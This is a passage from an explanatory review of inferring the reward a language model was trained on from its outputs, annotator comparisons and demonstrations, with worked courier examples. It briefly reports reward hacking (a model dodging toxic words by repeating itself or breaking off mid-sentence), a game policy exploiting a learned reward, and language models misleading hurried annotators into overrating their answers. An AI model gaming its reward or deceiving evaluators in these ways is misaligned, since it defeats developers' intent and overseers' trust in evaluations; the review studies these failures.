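An auditor may want to know what reward a language model was trained on but have only its answers. *IR³* (2026) turns such answers into comparisons by pairing one from the trained model with one from the baseline, in random order. If training reached the best policy for its reward, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the first answer, y₁, came from the trained model is σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β), because Z(x) and the baseline probabilities cancel. A reward model that learns to tell the two sources apart therefore recovers r/β, up to a constant for each prompt.

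Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether a known reward could be recovered. They used a toxicity classifier to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then inferred a reward from pairs of answers, one non-toxic from the trained model and one toxic from the model before this training. The best inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. When they trained a new 70-million-parameter model on the inferred reward, its probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward had much effect.

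One training run produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it reflects a range of human preferences. But the versions came from different stages of the same run, not from different people, so the variety shows only that the data left the reward undetermined.

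Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of fixed text features and updated the distribution over five rounds of data. For a model with one billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round and the inferred reward ranked new pairs more accurately.

They then used the average reward from each round to train the original model. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these failures. This is direct evidence that ambiguity in a reward can harm the model trained on it. However, a narrow distribution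 does not prove that the reward is correct, because the distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. *Learning from Failures* (2025) suggests concentrating on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence, because these are the most informative.

### What an annotator's choice measures

A 73% preference for one answer could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that 73% of annotators strongly prefer it and 27% strongly prefer the other. In the second case, a model that serves the 27% would need a different reward.

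*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses such variation by giving each answer a spread as well as an average reward. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every preference unchanged. The paper therefore adds judgements of whether an answer meets two fixed standards. If an answer's reward is normally distributed, and 84% of judgements put it above a standard of 0 and 50% above a standard of 2, its average and spread must both be 2. If the standards mean the same thing for every prompt, these judgements also fix the constants that comparisons leave undetermined.

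Annotators may also pay little attention or have habits, such as choosing the longer answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log odds of a choice as

attention × (difference in reward) + default.

A 73% preference could then come from a gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 10 with a tenth of the attention, or no gap and a default of 1. The paper proves that any reward fits any set of comparison frequencies if the attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair. This is the problem of the unknown planner again, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot solve it. Showing the same answers in both orders could reveal a habit of choosing whichever comes first, but telling a habit of choosing long answers from a real preference for detail would require another assumption.

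Annotators can also be wrong about what they are judging. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

Even an annotator who sees everything may judge a fragment by what is likely to happen next. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, warns that this leads observers to confuse reward with value. Suppose people compare the drive to the warehouse, which earns −1, with the direct delivery, which earns 6. If they consider only what happens in each fragment, they almost never choose the drive. But if they expect a delivery to follow, they value the drive at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and choose it 88% of the time. An observer who ignores this expectation will infer that the drive itself earns 8. A machine trained on that reward would drive to the warehouse repeatedly without delivering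 anything if it could return to the depot without a penalty.

Something similar happened in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A policy trained on people's comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, which Van Roy attributes to this confusion.

Van Roy describes a remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It adds the value of a fragment's final state to the fragment's score and learns both rewards and values from the choices. This makes the model of the annotator more realistic but brings back the end-point ambiguity. Shaping lowers the value of the final state by exactly the amount it adds to the fragment's return there, so the two changes cancel. When two fragments start in the same state, people who judge this way make the same choice under a shaped reward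 as under the original, so these comparisons, like demonstrations, cannot distinguish the two rewards.

### Using both kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, provided neither already contains all the information in the other. In the courier's problem, noiseless comparisons of fragments show that people would rather do nothing than drive to the warehouse, which excludes the shaped reward of 1.5 for that drive. Demonstrations by an entropy-regularised courier with λ = 1 show that the warehouse route is worth exactly 2 more than the direct one, which excludes the reward of 7.9. The two kinds of data together still don't determine the reward uniquely. For example, rewards of −1.1 for the drive to the warehouse, 9 for the delivery from there and 5 for the direct route fit both.

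Skalse and colleagues expect combining comparisons with demonstrations to have limited benefit in practice, because most sources of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. If people's answers are noisy in exactly the way the model assumes, and there are unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, then an entropy-regularised agent's trajectories would add no information about the reward.

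Demonstrations can still help test the model of the annotators. The observer who wrongly inferred a reward of 8 for driving to the warehouse would value that route at 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, compared with 6 for the direct route. A courier with λ = 1 would then almost never drive directly, but the real courier does so 12% of the time. The observer can detect the mistake from this mismatch only if they know λ, because a courier with λ = 5.5 would also drive directly 12% of the time under the wrong reward.
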